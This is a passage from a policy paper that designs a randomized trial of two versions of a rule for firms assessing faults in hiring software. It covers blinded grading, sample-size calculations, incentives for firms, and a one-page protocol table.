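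Job applicants should help choose the faults, because firms often overlook harms to people outside the company. The CybeRights note proposes involving affected people from the design stage, with money, accessible documents and enough time to respond, and giving them a seat on the committee that makes the decisions. A sponsor could get around this by inviting one friendly charity, so the organisers should recruit through several job centres, unions and disability groups.

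Two graders who don't know the firm or the version score each assessment. Every firm fills in the same answer form, because a checklist's headings would reveal the version. The graders also count false alarms, because otherwise a firm could score ten by listing every fault it could imagine.

The number of firms depends on how much their scores vary and how small a difference the ministry cares about. For each group, the approximate number is

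2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

1. If scores have a standard deviation of two faults, and the ministry wants to detect a difference of one, each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 4, or 63 firms. That makes 126.
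2. If 20% of firms drop out, 158 have to start.
3. If half the firms refuse, the organisers have to invite 316.

With only twelve firms, as in the first report on the official's desk, a trial of this kind could reliably detect only a difference of more than three faults out of ten. The number of firms needed also depends heavily on the standard deviation. If it were three faults instead of two, each group would need 142 firms. The organisers should therefore estimate it first by trying the task on about ten firms, which should not take part in the main trial.

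This trial can show which version works better, but not whether either is better than no rule. To find that out, the ministry would need another 63 firms that assess the product as they do now.

Firms also have no reason to hide anything about a fictional product. Each firm should therefore also assess one of its own products, knowing that the regulator will read the result, and independent testers should examine a random 20 of those products. Twenty is too few to compare the two versions precisely, but enough to show whether firms commonly leave out serious risks.

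### Whether strict terms deter firms

Companies may object that nobody will volunteer on these terms, which is a serious concern because even a perfect protocol is useless without firms. But a registered plan, a lottery and a publication date place almost no burden on a firm. Giving access to its raw records and publishing its failures are more burdensome, so the ministry can reserve those requirements for trials that might lead to a waiver or a weaker rule. If the ministry only wants to know whether a clause is confusing, a few interviews are enough.

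Some large companies have accepted strict terms. Vehicle makers still fund HEI 25 years after the reanalysis. Meta gave outside academics the final say, and Wagner thought it did so mainly because its researchers wanted people to take their work seriously. A company with a good product has the same motive, because a favourable result persuades more people when the company could not have arranged it. Start-ups have less money and less reputation to protect, so they may well be less willing to accept such terms.

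Other firms may object less than they first appear to. Ho and colleagues suggest that the testing ban in the law school's contract may have been boilerplate that the vendor did not feel strongly about keeping.

The ministry can also make participation more attractive. The appliedAI Institute for Europe recommends predictable procedures and access to data and testing facilities, especially for small firms. Paying firms for their time would also help. If the trial takes each firm 40 hours and the ministry pays £40 an hour, paying 158 firms would cost about £253,000. The draft documentation rule would cost firms an estimated £11.2 million every year, so even an expensive trial would cost much less than a bad rule. The payment must not depend on what a firm finds.

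If strict terms put off a third of the firms, 84 would finish instead of 126, and the trial could still reliably detect a difference of about 1.2 faults. The greater danger is that the firms with the most to hide would be the ones to leave. A ministry can avoid this by requiring participation, if it has the legal power. Otherwise, it can test how much the strict terms deter firms before the main trial, by offering them to 100 randomly chosen firms and lighter terms to another 100. If 50 accept the strict terms and 55 the lighter ones, the strict terms probably put off few firms. If only 15 accept the strict terms and 55 the lighter ones, the ministry should find out which term is responsible and look for another way to get the same protection.

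### The protocol on one page

| Item | What the organisers commit to |
|---|---|
| Question | Do firms find more serious faults in hiring software under the procedure or under the checklist? |
| Funding | The ministry and the industry each pay half into a fund before the trial starts. Neither can withdraw the money. |
| Control | An independent board chooses the research team by open competition. Funders may comment on the plan but can't veto it. |
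| Affected people | Twelve paid job applicants help to choose the faults and comment on the draft report. Two sit on the board. |
| Firms | A lottery from a list of all affected firms, with extra places for large ones and a numbered reserve list. 158 start, so that at least 126 finish. |
| Assignment | A statistician outside the ministry and the industry assigns firms to the two versions at random, within each size group. |
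| Task | Each firm assesses the fictional product and one of its own, and records its hours. |
| Main measure | The number of the ten planted faults that a firm finds |
| Other measures | False alarms, staff hours, quality of the proposed remedies, and serious risks that firms left out when assessing their own products |
| Grading | Two independent graders score each assessment without knowing the firm or the version. A third settles disagreements. |
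| Data | The regulator and the research team hold all the raw answers. Other researchers may reanalyse them in a secure facility. |
| Analysis | The team compares average scores, counting every firm in the group to which the lottery assigned it. The plan states how the team will treat missing scores. |
| Decision | The ministry prefers the checklist if firms using it find at least one more fault on average, the 95% interval excludes zero, and it takes no more than 20 extra hours. It prefers the procedure if the reverse is true. Otherwise, it treats the result as inconclusive. |
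| Registration | The board publishes the plan on 1 March 2027, before it invites any firm. It keeps the faults secret until the trial ends, but deposits a sealed list with the regulator. |
| Publication | All results appear on 30 September 2027, whatever they show, with the number of firms that refused or dropped out. Funders publish their comments afterwards. |
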